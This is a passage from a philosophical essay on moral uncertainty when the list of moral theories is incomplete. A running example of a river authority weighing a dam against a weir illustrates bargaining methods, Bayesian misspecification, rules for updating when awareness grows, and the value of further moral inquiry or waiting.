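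Replacing T3 with a catch-all that values every option equally makes every candidate tie, because the catch-all's gain over the disagreement point is always zero, which makes the whole product zero. Greaves notes in the slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that the method "falls near-silent" as soon as the agent has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally, and lists this among the open problems. The random dictator lottery isn't well defined in this case, because the catch-all has no single favourite option. The authority could leave the catch-all out of the product. T1's and T2's exponents would then be 0.54 and 0.36, in the same ratio as before, so the result would be the same as if the authority had never reserved any credence.

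Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, but in the abstract of the published version they call it an open question which of the two is better. An incomplete list of theories is a reason to be especially wary of taking inaction as the disagreement point, because adding a theory with almost no credence can then overturn the result.

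### Dividing a budget

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) proposes Moral Marketplace Theory for choices about resources that can be divided, such as money for charity, unlike the choice of whether to build a dam. The agent gives each theory's representative a share of her resources equal to her credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. If they can't agree, each spends its share on what its theory recommends, and this outcome is the disagreement point. When a theory is missing from the list, its share goes to the listed theories.

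In one of their examples, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which she should help create more happy people, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or bed nets against malaria. Spending everything on fertility treatment is worth 10 according to total utilitarianism and −10 according to anti-natalism, and contraception has the opposite values. Spending everything on bed nets is worth 3 according to both. Without a contract, half the money goes to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the effects cancel out. The representatives therefore agree to spend it all on bed nets.

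If Jane had never heard of anti-natalism, she would spend everything on fertility treatment, the worst result by anti-natalist standards. Even a 10% credence in anti-natalism would improve this result by those standards. Without a contract, the anti-natalist representative would spend a tenth of the money on contraception, and the overall division would be worth 8 according to total utilitarianism and −8 according to anti-natalism. Under the version of the Nash formula that Kaczmarek and colleagues use, which has no exponents, the representatives would agree to put about 22% into bed nets and the rest into fertility treatment. This division is worth about 8.5 according to total utilitarianism and −7.1 according to anti-natalism.

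A representative of the catch-all would have a share but no idea how to use it. This differs from a similar-looking case that Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss, in which George has some credence in a demanding utilitarian theory and much more in a common-sense morality that permits him either to buy his dream car or to give the money to charity. The common-sense representative has no reason to make a contract, and Kaczmarek and colleagues think either use of its share would be appropriate. Common-sense morality permits both uses, whereas the catch-all leaves open whether one of them is seriously wrong, so it would be a mistake to treat its lack of guidance as permission.

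For choices that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving the representatives lottery tickets instead of money. The agent could accept the result of the draw or, as in Bostrom's parliament, choose the option most likely to win. They disagree among themselves about whether it is acceptable to decide serious moral questions by chance. A ticket for the catch-all would raise the same difficulty as a reserved seat, since the authority would have to decide what to do if that ticket won.

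### Saving a share for later

The authority might put the catch-all's share of its budget in a reserve, to be spent once it discovers a new theory. This works for things that can be divided and saved, such as money, but not for a decision about whether to flood a valley. Even a reserve of money is useful only if it can still buy what is valuable according to the new theory.

The listed theories' representatives would also have little reason to save it. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, an earlier account of the same general kind, stipulates that each representative is certain that its own theory is true. If an infallible oracle were about to reveal the true theory, each would expect to hear its own named. T1's and T2's representatives would therefore see no point in saving money for a rival they expect will never need it, so the authority would have to impose the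 reserve on them.

Lloyd thinks that when an agent's credence moves to a new theory, she shouldn't be bound by the "dead hand" of her past credences. He would have her reconsider the whole sequence of choices she has faced as if she had always had her present credences, work out which contracts the representatives would have made, and do what those contracts require now. This gives a newly discovered theory a claim on her current resources even if she never saved anything for it.

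Whether the new theory benefits depends on what it would have traded. In one of Lloyd's examples, an agent must spend 100 units now on goods D or E, and another 100 later on E or F. According to one theory, each unit of D is worth 10, E is worth 2 and F is worth 1. According to the other, D is worth 1, E is worth 2 and F is worth 10. With equal credence in both, the representatives agree to buy only D now and only F later. These purchases are worth 1,100 according to each theory, compared with 750 without a contract.

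Suppose instead that the agent has already spent the first 100 units on D when she discovers the theory that favours F, and that she then gives this theory a credence of 50%. Under Lloyd's rule, she should spend all of the second 100 on F. F then receives as much as it would have if she had known about the theory from the start.

The result is much less fair if she discovers the theory that favours D only after the first purchase. Knowing only the other theory, she will have spent the first 100 units on E. Lloyd's rule still requires her to spend the second 100 on F, because those are the terms of the imagined contract. The theory that favours D ends up with 300 points instead of 1,100, since its representative gave up influence over the second purchase in exchange for a first purchase that never took place.

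Lloyd anticipates that an agent might fail to carry out the first half of such a contract, and replies that she can then be reproached for acting inappropriately. That reply doesn't cover this case, because buying E was appropriate given her credences at the time. A rule for newly discovered theories should probably account for what the agent actually did as well as what the representatives would have agreed to.

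### Adding a worldview to an existing tool

Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool is a web application that lets users try several of these methods on a charity budget. Users choose worldviews, give each one delegates in proportion to their credence in it, and select a method such as MEC, approval voting or Nash bargaining. In the voting methods, the delegates usually choose between ways of dividing the money, such as 90% to a tuberculosis project and 10% to direct cash transfers.

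The tool comes with a set of worldviews, but users can change them or create their own. A worldview consists of an attitude to risk and scores between 0 and 1 for such things as which beings matter, whether future people count as much as present ones, and how much pleasure or justice contributes to value. A user who discovers a theory that combines these elements in a new way can therefore give it delegates. T3 is harder to add because the tool's list of beings includes only people and various kinds of animals, not rivers. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that worldviews may have dimensions that the tool doesn't capture, and suggests that future versions could add them.

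The tool's list of ingredients therefore limits which theories can have delegates, even though the list of worldviews is open. The authority could give ten seats to a worldview in which fish matter, and its delegates might well oppose the dam. But they might change their votes if the dam had a good fish ladder, whereas T3's delegates would not.

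## Noticing a missing theory and adding it to the list

Suppose the river authority looks for evidence that would help it decide between T1 and T2. It draws twenty past building projects at random from its archive and asks a panel of thoughtful people whether each was morally acceptable. Most of the projects helped poor districts, so the authority expects more approval if T2 is true. It thinks each project has a 70% chance of the answer "acceptable" if T1 is true and a 90% chance if T2 is. The panel accepts 10 of the 20. (The figures are fictional, and the sums treat the twenty answers as independent.)

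An "acceptable" answer is 0.7/0.9 times as likely on T1 as on T2, and an "unacceptable" answer is 0.3/0.1 times as likely. Together the answers favour T1 by

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.9}\right)^{10} \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.1}\right)^{10} \approx 4{,}800 \text{ to } 1$$

The authority's credence in T1 rises from 60% to about 99.99%, even though T1 fits the answers badly. If T1 were true, the panel would accept 10 or fewer projects only 4.8% of the time. The authority is nearly certain of T1 only because T2 fits far worse, giving that result a chance of about 7 in a million.

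### Learning when the truth is not on the list

Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the truth lies outside the set of hypotheses under consideration. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose the real chance of an "acceptable" answer is 50%. On average, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of T1 by about 1.53. After 100 answers, evenly split, those odds exceed a billion billion to one, even though the chance of getting 50 or fewer "acceptable" answers if T1 were true is only about 1 in 45,000.

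The statistician Robert Berk proved a general result of this kind in 1966. Under certain technical conditions, a Bayesian's credence concentrates on whichever of her hypotheses lie closest to the truth, even if all of them are false. The relevant measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For answers of two kinds, with a true rate $q$ and a predicted rate $p$, it is

$$D = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

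With $q = 0.5$, the divergence is 0.087 for T1 and 0.511 for T2, so credence goes to T1. Divergence can rank theories differently from distance in percentage points. If the true rate were 81%, T2's prediction of 90% would be closer in percentage points, but credence would still go to T1 because each "unacceptable" answer counts so heavily against T2.

If few of the projects affected rivers, T1 could predict the panel's answers best and still be badly wrong about the dam. Near-certainty in T1 also makes the authority's choice harder to correct, because it raises the dam's lead over the weir from 1.4 points to 3. T3 now needs a credence of about 7.3% to change the choice, instead of 3.6%.

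### Testing the fit separately

The odds between T1 and T2 depend only on how well the two theories fit the answers relative to each other, so they can't show that both fit badly. The authority has to ask how surprising the answers would be on each theory taken alone. The figure of 4.8% is one measure of this for T1. It isn't the probability that T1 is true, and it doesn't settle whether to keep it. The authority would reject T1 at a conventional cut-off of 5%, but not if it also counted equally improbable results at the high end, which would raise the figure to about 8%.

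An authority with a catch-all could try to use one calculation instead of a separate test. Suppose it gives the catch-all a probability of 10% and assumes that, if neither T1 nor T2 is true, the panel is equally likely to accept any number of projects from 0 to 20. If the panel accepts 10, the catch-all's probability rises to 22%. If the panel instead accepts 50 out of 100, and the authority assumes that any number from 0 to 100 was equally likely, it rises to 99%. The authority does notice the poor fit, but only because it assumes something about unlisted theories for which it has no evidence. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, argues that a catch-all should have neither a prior probability nor a likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true). If he is right, the authority needs the separate test.

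The authority can look for a pattern in the errors to help identify the missing theory, since a poor fit alone doesn't identify it. Suppose eight of the twenty projects altered a watercourse, and the panel accepted only one of these but nine of the other twelve. T1 fits the twelve well, but it gives only about a 0.13% chance that the panel would accept one or none of the eight. This suggests that the authority has overlooked something about water. However, anyone who sorts the same twenty projects by enough features will find a striking pattern by chance, so the authority should check whether this one holds for projects it hasn't yet examined.

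### What counts as evidence in ethics

The test assumes that the panel's answers are evidence about morality. Vallinder considers several kinds of observation that a Bayesian could treat as moral evidence. One is testimony. If you think someone is a good judge of moral questions, her saying that an act is wrong should raise your credence that it is. Another is guilt, if you believe that guilt tends to follow wrongdoing. If you think guilt merely keeps people obedient, you should give it no weight. Even if you believe that guilt tends to follow wrongdoing, you learn nothing from guilt that you fully expected to feel.

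The dispute is over whether anyone can check these sources. Unlike a weather forecaster, a moral adviser has little or no agreed record of past successes.

John Rawls instead proposed filtering out judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. For the dam, this would exclude the judgments of villagers who might lose their homes and customers who want cheap electricity. The filter removes an obvious source of bias, but it also excludes the judgments of some of the people who know most about what the dam would do.

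Even a well-filtered judgment may be wrong. When the panel's answers conflict with T1, the authority has a reason to look for a missing theory, but it can't tell from the 4.8% whether to doubt T1 or the panel. The answers can also fit T1 perfectly while T3 is true. If everyone on the panel assumes that only people count, they will overlook the river for the same reason the authority did. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that no theory is missing.

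### Two ways for awareness to grow

If the search succeeds and someone proposes T3, the authority's awareness grows. Philosophers distinguish two ways this can happen. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone who thinks the film at her local cinema will be in French or German, and either a thriller or a comedy. If she realises that it could be a drama, her awareness grows by expansion, because she adds a possibility that is incompatible with the old ones. If she realises that the language could be easy or difficult, it grows by refinement, because she divides possibilities she already had.

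T3 is incompatible with T1 and T2, so adding it expands the list. The authority would instead refine the list if it noticed that "worst-off" in T2 could mean either those who are worst off now or those whose lives go worst as a whole.

Vallinder argues that awareness growth is also needed to make sense of reflective equilibrium, the widely used method of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until the principles account for the judgments. In his example, someone believes that it was wrong to order steak for lunch and that she would have to save a drowning child. She then notices that a single principle, "maximize total happiness", would explain both judgments, though she previously had no attitude to it. Later she hears of a surgeon who could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five, and she has to form a judgment about a case she had never imagined. If she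 thinks the surgeon must not do it, she has to give up her principle.

Vallinder points out that even people who know the main moral theories can discover new ways to make a familiar theory precise. Hedonistic utilitarians, for instance, have to decide whether pleasure includes wanting something or only liking it.

In Vallinder's model, a new principle is a refinement because it is one specific way the judgments it entails could be true. Adding T3 therefore expands a list of theories but refines the claim "it is wrong to dam a river". This distinction matters because the proposed rules for revising credences can differ for expansions and refinements.

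### Keeping the old ratios

If the authority's credences in T1 and T2 add up to 1, it has none left for T3. Conditionalization, the usual Bayesian rule for learning from evidence, can't raise a credence of 0, so to give T3 any credence the authority has to use some other rule to lower its credence in T1, T2 or both.

The economists Karni and Vierø proposed one in 2013, which they call reverse Bayesianism. It keeps the ratios between the old credences:

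$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Here $P$ is the agent's credence before her awareness grows and $P^+$ is her credence afterwards. If T3 enters at 0.1, the credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in the other two theories fall to 0.54 and 0.36. The 3.6% threshold for T3 depends on this rule. The rule resembles conditionalization run backwards, since an authority that later ruled out T3 would return to credences of 0.6 and 0.4. The rule doesn't determine T3's initial credence.

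Vallinder attributes a closely related rule, awareness rigidity, to the philosopher Richard Bradley:

$$P^+(A \mid \text{the old possibilities}) = P(A)$$

If the agent supposes that one of the possibilities she already knew about is true, her credences should be what they were before. The authority must still have a credence of 0.6 in T1, supposing that T1 or T2 is true. This gives the same result as reverse Bayesianism for T1 and T2 themselves.

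The rules differ over claims that could be true on both an old theory and the new one. One such claim is that the dam would wrong someone or something. At first this is true only on T2, because of the displaced villagers, so the authority's credence in it is 0.4. The claim is also true on T3, so once T3 enters at 0.1, credence in the claim should be 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.46, while credence in T1 is 0.54. Awareness rigidity allows this, since credence in the claim given that T1 or T2 is true is still 0.36/0.9 = 0.4. But the ratio between T1 and the claim has changed, which reverse Bayesianism forbids if it applies to every pair of claims. To keep all the ratios, the authority would have to give T2 and the claim the same credence, which would leave T3 with a credence of zero.

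### Another tenant and another coin

Mahtani (2020) raised this objection in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* with the following example. You are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower, and your credence is 0.5 that the singer is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. You then realize that there might be another tenant. If you keep all the old ratios between your credences, "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay equal, so your credence that the singer is the other tenant must be 0.

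A natural repair is to preserve only the ratio between your credences in the most specific possibilities, the landlord and Bob. This works for the flat but fails in Mahtani's second case. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you think that every such coin has a lion on the tails side. Then you realise that some have Stonehenge instead. Your credences in heads and tails should stay at 0.5, and only your credence in the lion should fall to make room for Stonehenge. The two cases have the same structure but require different answers, so Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction can fix the rule. Awareness rigidity also gives the wrong result for the coin. It would keep your credence in heads, given that the outcome is heads or a lion, at 0.5, so your credence in heads would have to fall along with your credence in the lion.

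T3 could be like either case, depending on why the authority gave T2 a credence of 0.4. If the authority found T2 plausible in itself, T3 is like the other tenant. If it was first drawn to the conclusion that the dam would be a wrong, and accepted T2 only because it was the one explanation available, T3 is like Stonehenge and should take its credence from T2.

| Source of T3's credence | T1 | T2 | T3 | Credence in T3 at which the weir overtakes the dam |
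|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 and T2 in proportion | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 3.6% |
| T2 only | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.8% |
| T1 only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.4% |

The thresholds are so close that the authority can usually choose between the dam and the weir without settling this dispute. The choice depends much more on how much credence T3 gets than on where that credence comes from.

Mahtani's own proposal is relevant to that size. She argues that people often have attitudes towards possibilities they haven't consciously considered. Someone visiting a communal house for the first time would be mildly surprised to meet another tenant, whereas an old friend visiting a small flat they knew well would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so something else about their states of mind must explain the difference. Similarly, engineers who had always felt uneasy about burying streams in pipes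 might find T3 plausible as soon as they heard it. On this view, part of the authority's task is to find out what it was already disposed to believe. Mahtani doesn't claim that this works for radically new concepts, and some moral theories may depend on such concepts.

### When a new explanation weakens an old one

The ratios can also change because the new possibility affects how the old evidence bears on the old claims. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, your partner says she has to work late, but you then see her enter your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair, not just warm friends. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. It seems reasonable to lower your credence in the affair relative to your credence that they are warm friends, but reverse Bayesianism rules this out.

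A moral version needs claims less specific than T1 and T2. Suppose the authority has a credence of 0.6 that benefits to people simply add up and 0.4 that benefits to the worst-off count for more. It leans towards adding up because of an old case in which some poor farmers dammed a stream, and prosperous towns downstream lost more than the farmers gained. The authority is convinced that damming the stream was wrong. It thinks it would have a 90% chance of forming this conviction if benefits simply add up, but only a 10% chance if the worst-off count for more. The conviction therefore multiplied the odds that benefits simply add up by 9, from 1:6 to 3:2.

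Now the authority realises that the farmers may have wronged the stream. Suppose that, leaving the old case aside, it would give this idea a credence of 10% on either view of benefits. If the idea is true, the conviction has a 90% chance on both views. The chance of the conviction if the worst-off count for more is now

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

The conviction favours adding up by only 5:1, so the odds on adding up fall from 3:2 to 5:6, and the authority should lean slightly towards the worst-off. Its credence that streams can be wronged rises from 10% to about 32%, because that idea explains the conviction well. The new idea divides both old claims, so this is a refinement, and awareness rigidity would also have kept the credence in adding up at 0.6.

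The example wouldn't work with T1 and T2 as they stand, because both are incompatible with T3. By Bayes's theorem, the odds between T1 and T2 depend only on their initial odds and on how well each predicts the evidence. Finding a third theory changes neither, unless it leads the authority to reconsider them. Steele and Stefánsson accept that reverse Bayesianism may be defensible when the new possibility is incompatible with the old ones. But people often have credences in looser moral claims, such as "the worst-off matter more", which are compatible with many theories nobody has proposed.

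A defender of the rule can divide the change into two steps, as Vallinder does for reflective equilibrium. While the agent is formulating principles, her credences in particular judgments stay fixed, because the principles are supposed to explain those judgments. She may revise the judgments later, when she reflects on the principles. Steele and Stefánsson reject a similar division in their own examples, because the second step looks like a change of mind with nothing to prompt it. In the case of the farmers, the second step does have a prompt, since the authority has found another explanation for a conviction it already had. But the division doesn't make reverse Bayesianism a guide to the authority's final credences, which are the ones the authority needs for MEC.

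### Whether the usual arguments carry over

Philosophers have several arguments for conditionalization, the standard rule for updating credences on new evidence. These arguments are based on accuracy or on the consequences of acting on one's credences. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* examines what six of them imply when someone discovers a new possibility instead of new evidence. All six support conditionalization for new evidence, but they support three different norms for awareness growth.

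Two of the arguments compare plans for changing one's credences by their expected results. To calculate those results, the agent has to know what each plan would have her believe in each possible situation. But the situations she has considered don't specify which new ideas will occur to her, so these arguments don't constrain how she changes her credences when one does.

Another two require her present credence to be a weighted average of the credences she might adopt later. This rules out little in practice. If the authority's credence in T1 rose from 0.6 to 0.9 when it heard of T3, the authority could still meet the requirement if an equally likely discovery would have lowered that credence to 0.3.

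The last two arguments use the agent's old credences to select her new ones. For refinements, they require her to keep her old credences in the old claims. Pettigrew thinks this is too strict. Suppose you have credence 1/3 that your friend Jan is a liberal, 1/3 that she is a centrist and 1/3 that she is a conservative, and then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You may reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, which raises your credence that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. The two arguments impose no constraint on expansions, because the old credences don't cover all the possibilities.

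Pettigrew adds that old credences can guide a person only while she still sees the world through them. She often stops doing so when she learns of new possibilities, typically because she realises that she would have started with different credences if she had known of those possibilities. Usually this affects only some of her credences. Learning of T3, for example, might lead the authority to rethink what it believes about dams but not about promises.

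A betting argument explains why the authority can't keep its credences of 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2. It would pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if T1 is true, and 40p for a bet that returns £1 if T2 is true. Together, the bets break even if T1 or T2 is true and lose £1 if T3 is true, so the authority can lose but never gain. Pettigrew regards this as a weaker sign of irrationality than a guaranteed loss, but still a reason to revise. The argument doesn't determine how much credence T3 should get.

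Vallinder similarly concludes that two people with the same credences can make the same discovery and rationally end up with very different credences. Romanovskiy is more optimistic. He agrees that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions, but argues that it can still be part of a systematic procedure even when it fails.

### Starting again with a longer list

Pettigrew mentions the option of starting again with credences over the enlarged set of possibilities, then updating on all the evidence. For the panel's answers, this can give a very different result from adding T3 at the end. Suppose that, if T3 is true, each project has a 50% chance of getting the answer "acceptable". If the authority starts with 57% in T1, 38% in T2 and 5% in T3, the twenty answers raise its credence in T3 to about 33%, and MEC favours the weir. If it instead adds T3 at 5% after the answers have made it nearly certain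 of T1, and reduces its other credences in proportion, MEC favours the dam by 7.5 to 6.55.

The two authorities mean different things by 5%. The first is judging how plausible T3 is apart from the panel's answers, and the second how plausible it is given everything known. Either approach can be sensible, but mixing them would be a mistake. If people find T3 plausible largely because it explains the panel's answers, an authority that starts with that credence and then updates on the same answers counts them twice.

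An authority that already had a catch-all can add T3 without changing its credences in T1 or T2. Suppose it has credence 0.54 in T1, 0.36 in T2 and 0.1 in the catch-all. If T3 takes the whole 0.1, the authority ends up with the same credences that an authority with no catch-all would have reached through reverse Bayesianism. If T3 takes only part of the 0.1, and the rest of the catch-all still treats the options as equally good, the weir has higher expected choiceworthiness than the dam once T3's credence passes about 0.033.

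The advantage is limited, because the size of the catch-all was a guess made before anyone had heard of T3. If T3 turns out to be very plausible, it may deserve more than 0.1, and the authority will have to lower T1 or T2 after all. It also seems wrong to use up the catch-all, since discovering an overlooked theory is, if anything, a reason to suspect that there are others. If the authority gives T3 0.1, keeps another 0.1 in the catch-all, and preserves the ratio of T1 to T2, it will have to reduce them to 0.48 and 0.32.

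### Choices already made

The authority may discover T3 only after it has built the dam. Its decision was still appropriate in one sense, since MEC favoured the dam given its credences at the time. Even a good result would not have shown that it had considered enough. Steele and Stefánsson open *Beyond Uncertainty* with a simplified version of a 1920s Australian decision to release a moth that might destroy the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Their conservationist considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it will then eat native plants. The real moth eradicated the cactus, but some other species that Australians introduced to control pests did serious harm. A decision-maker who overlooked that risk was lucky if things went well. The authority is more open to criticism if it had seen the panel object to seven of the eight projects that altered a watercourse, and still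 built the dam without asking why.

What the authority should do now is a separate question, because its options have changed. It can keep the dam as it is, open the sluices for part of each year, or remove it. Some of what T3 condemns has already happened, and no option can alter that. Suppose the remaining values are as follows, with credences of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.1:

| Option | T1 | T2 | T3 | Expected choiceworthiness |
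|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the dam as it is | 0 | 0 | −20 | −2 |
| Open the sluices for part of the year | −1 | −0.5 | −8 | −1.52 |
| Remove the dam | −8 | −3 | 0 | −5.4 |

The authority should open the sluices. If the ratio of its credences in T1 and T2 stays the same, it would need a credence of more than 39% in T3 for removing the dam to be the best option, although 3.6% would have been enough to stop it from building. The threshold is higher because removing the dam loses a lot of value according to T1 and T2, and gains less according to T3 than never building it would have, not because of a bias towards whatever already exists.

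Pettigrew makes a similar point about credences. Someone who changes her credence in rain from one value to another, without new evidence, would have been more accurate overall if she had held a suitable value between the two all along. But when she reconsiders, she can't change what she believed earlier, so this doesn't tell her what to believe now. Likewise, the authority can't go back and choose not to build the dam.

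The authority also has to judge T3 after investing in a dam that T3 condemns. Its opinion of T3 is suspect by Rawls's standard, because the authority stands to gain from finding the theory implausible. It would do better to ask people who had no part in building the dam.

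## Deciding whether to investigate, wait or do without a list

Suppose the river authority hasn't built anything yet, and someone offers to tell it for certain whether T1 or T2 is true. If the answer is T1, it will build the dam, which is then worth 10. If the answer is T2, it will build the weir, which is then worth 6. Its expected result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. Without the answer it would build the dam, with an expected choiceworthiness of 8, so the answer is worth 0.4 points. (The sums on the river in this section are again illustrations.)

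For any list, the value of learning which theory is true is

$$\sum_i C(T_i)\,\max_A CW_i(A) \;-\; \max_A EC(A)$$

The first part is what the agent expects to achieve if she can choose the best option under whichever theory turns out to be true. The second is what she expects to achieve with the best choice she can make now. MacAskill and colleagues take this rule from decision analysis, where people use it to decide how much to pay to learn facts such as tomorrow's weather, and argue that it applies equally to moral questions. Under the rule, information has value only if it might change the choice. The authority's 0.4 points come entirely from the 40% chance that it would switch to the weir and gain 1 point.

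Nobody can offer certainty about a disputed moral question. If a committee of philosophers would identify the true theory 90% of the time, its report is worth only 0.18 points. Below about 82%, the report is worth nothing, because the authority would build the dam whatever the committee concluded.

Moral information can be worth much more when the stakes are higher. MacAskill and colleagues imagine the leader of a foundation with $10 million to give. For every $100, a malaria charity would provide one extra year of healthy human life, and a campaign against battery cages would give 3,800 hens a year outside a cage. She has 99% credence that the hens' conditions don't matter and 1% credence that improving a year of one hen's life is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The malaria charity does more expected good, equivalent to 100,000 healthy human years compared with 38,000 for the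 campaign. But if she could find out for certain whether the hens' conditions matter, there is a 1% chance that she would move the money and gain the equivalent of 3.7 million more years. The information is therefore worth an expected 37,000 years, and she should be willing to spend about 27% of a fixed budget to get it. The share falls to 18.5% if philosophical argument is right 90% of the time, 2.9% if it is right 75% of the time, and zero if it is right 70% of the time.

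In their other example, a student is unsure how much more her family matters than strangers abroad. She should be willing to spend a little over 16 of her 40 working years studying ethics, if that would settle the question. MacAskill and colleagues don't conclude that she should study that long, since she might learn most of what she needs in a few years.

### Inquiry that could turn up a new theory

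The foundation leader and the student are each choosing between views they already know. MacAskill and colleagues define moral information broadly enough to include an argument for a theory the agent has never heard of, but their formula covers only the theories she already has some credence in. The authority's 0.4 points therefore don't account for the possibility of discovering T3.

If T3 is on the list with a credence of 10%, the authority plans to build the weir, and learning which of the three theories is true is worth 1.82 points. Most of this value comes from the chance of learning that T1 is true, in which case the authority could build the dam instead. But the calculation uses T3's values, which the authority doesn't have until it has discovered T3, so it can't calculate in advance what that discovery is worth.

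A catch-all can stand in for T3, with results that depend on what the authority assumes about its contents:

| What is on the list | Best choice now | Expected result after learning the truth | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 and T2 | Dam, 8 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| T1, T2 and T3 at 10% | Weir, 5.74 | 7.56 | 1.82 |
| T1, T2 and a 10% catch-all that gives every option 0 | Dam, 7.2 | 7.56 | 0.36 |
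| T1, T2 and a 10% catch-all with opposed theories | Dam, 7.2 | 9.16 | 1.96 |

In the last row, the authority thinks an unlisted theory has a 40% chance of having T3's values, a 40% chance of having the opposite values, and a 20% chance of treating the options as equal. Each option's average value under the catch-all is 0, as in the row above, so the authority's choice is the same. But the value of inquiry is more than five times as high, because it depends on how far the unlisted theories differ from one another, not only on their average. An authority with no idea which options unlisted theories favor may therefore have no reason to change its choice but a good reason to investigate first.

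This argument is vulnerable to fanaticism. If the opposed theories had a hundred times as much at stake, learning the truth would be worth about 160 points. The authority should then be willing to give up far more than the dam to learn it, unless it limits either the stakes of such theories or its credence in them.

Discovering a theory also differs from learning which known theory is true. Suppose a visitor would persuade the authority to give T3 a credence of 10%, and the authority would then choose the weir over the dam. By its present credences, this switch would be a loss, since the dam is worth 8 and the weir 6.6, but by its later credences it would be a gain of 2.54 points, since the dam is worth 3.2 and the weir 5.74. Free evidence never creates this conflict for an agent who plans to update by conditionalization, because by her present credences she can't expect it to worsen her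 choices. Steele and Stefánsson's principle is to defer to the preferences one expects to have later. This favours listening to the visitor, but the authority can apply the principle only if it has some idea of how its preferences would change.

A track record could supply an estimate of what further inquiry is worth. MacAskill and colleagues suggest asking how long one has spent on ethical research, how often it changed one's view, and how much those changes improved the expected value of one's decisions. This also works for missing theories, because it counts every change of view, including those prompted by ideas the agent hadn't considered before. If two of the authority's last ten inquiries changed a decision, and it later judged each change to be worth 5 points, it could expect the next inquiry to be worth about 1 point.

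They also report Christian Tarsney's objection that changes of view may be signs of overconfidence instead of progress. They reply that bias and conformity also keep people from changing their minds when they should. But this shows only that a track record could mislead in either direction, not that the errors cancel out.

The authority also has to choose the right kind of inquiry. A study of whether T1 or T2 is true could go on for years without anyone mentioning rivers. The authority would be more likely to find T3 by questioning what the two theories share.

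MacAskill and colleagues conclude that research into what people ought to do is one of the most important moral priorities of our time, and estimate that it probably receives less than 0.05% of the world's income. To show that such research has effects, they cite Locke's influence on the American Revolution, Mill's on women's suffrage, Marx's on socialism and communism, and Singer's on the animal rights movement. These examples are good evidence that moral philosophy changes the world, but weaker evidence that it does so for the better. People disagree, for instance, about whether Marx's influence was good.

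### Waiting

Inquiry takes time, and the authority may want to leave the river alone until it knows more. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if we are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims, preserving our ability to recognize value has great option value, which is the benefit of being able to choose later with better information. His concern was human extinction, which would end moral inquiry, but the reasoning also applies to a decision about a valley, and it doesn't require a penalty on irreversible options.

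Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will propose T3 during a year's delay and persuade the authority to give it 10% credence. Judged by the authority's later credences, the discovery would be worth 2.54 points, so the year is worth about 0.5 points. If the electricity lost to the delay is worth less than that, the authority should wait. If the chance of a discovery in the second year is only 10%, because the authority has already consulted the people most likely to help, that year is worth about 0.25 points. If the lost electricity is worth 0.3 points a year, the authority should therefore wait one year and then build. The catch-all will probably never be empty, but this doesn't justify waiting forever. The calculation is again only as reliable as the guess about T3's content.

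Waiting loses value according to T1, and it exposes the authority to unbounded losses under missing theories, just as building does. In *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, Rozendal (2019) considers whether option value is a good reason to reduce the risk of human extinction, and judges that value "neither clearly positive, nor big". Rozendal also holds that we can't wait until we have resolved our moral uncertainty and disagreement, and that doing nothing is a choice too.

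Option value may not be positive, partly because it depends on who will make the later choice. If the authority's successors are less thoughtful, or own shares in the electricity company, delay will leave the decision to worse judges. Option value is therefore least reliable in futures whose decision-makers have stopped caring about moral questions, which is where people would need it most.

Options can also disappear while people wait. *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that people's values, their institutions and the way they divide resources could become fixed within this century and stay that way indefinitely. If so, people who want to keep moral questions open may have to stop others from closing them. On a smaller scale, a private company may dam the river while the authority waits.

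The authority may be able to build the weir now and decide about the dam later, so that people have some benefit while they wait. Under T1, this would lose part of the dam's advantage for as long as the delay lasted, but not the full 10-point difference between the dam and doing nothing. If T3 is true, even this compromise does some moral harm, because the weir also blocks the river's flow.

### Credences without theories

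The authority could avoid some of these difficulties by giving up its list of theories. It could apply Jennifer Carr's approach, from *Normative Uncertainty without Theories*, to the whole decision and not just the catch-all, by assigning credences directly to hypotheses such as "the dam is 3 points better than the weir". If it gives that hypothesis a credence of 0.6 and gives 0.4 to "the weir is 1 point better", the dam's expected lead is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4, the same as before.

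Carr's approach seems to remove one kind of incompleteness, because the authority can spread its credence over every possible numerical gap between the dam and the weir. If it puts 10% on the weir being 38 points better, the weir's expected choiceworthiness is 2.54 points higher than the dam's, even though the authority has no theory about why the dam would be so bad. The approach would still miss only truths that no number can express, such as that the two options are incomparable.

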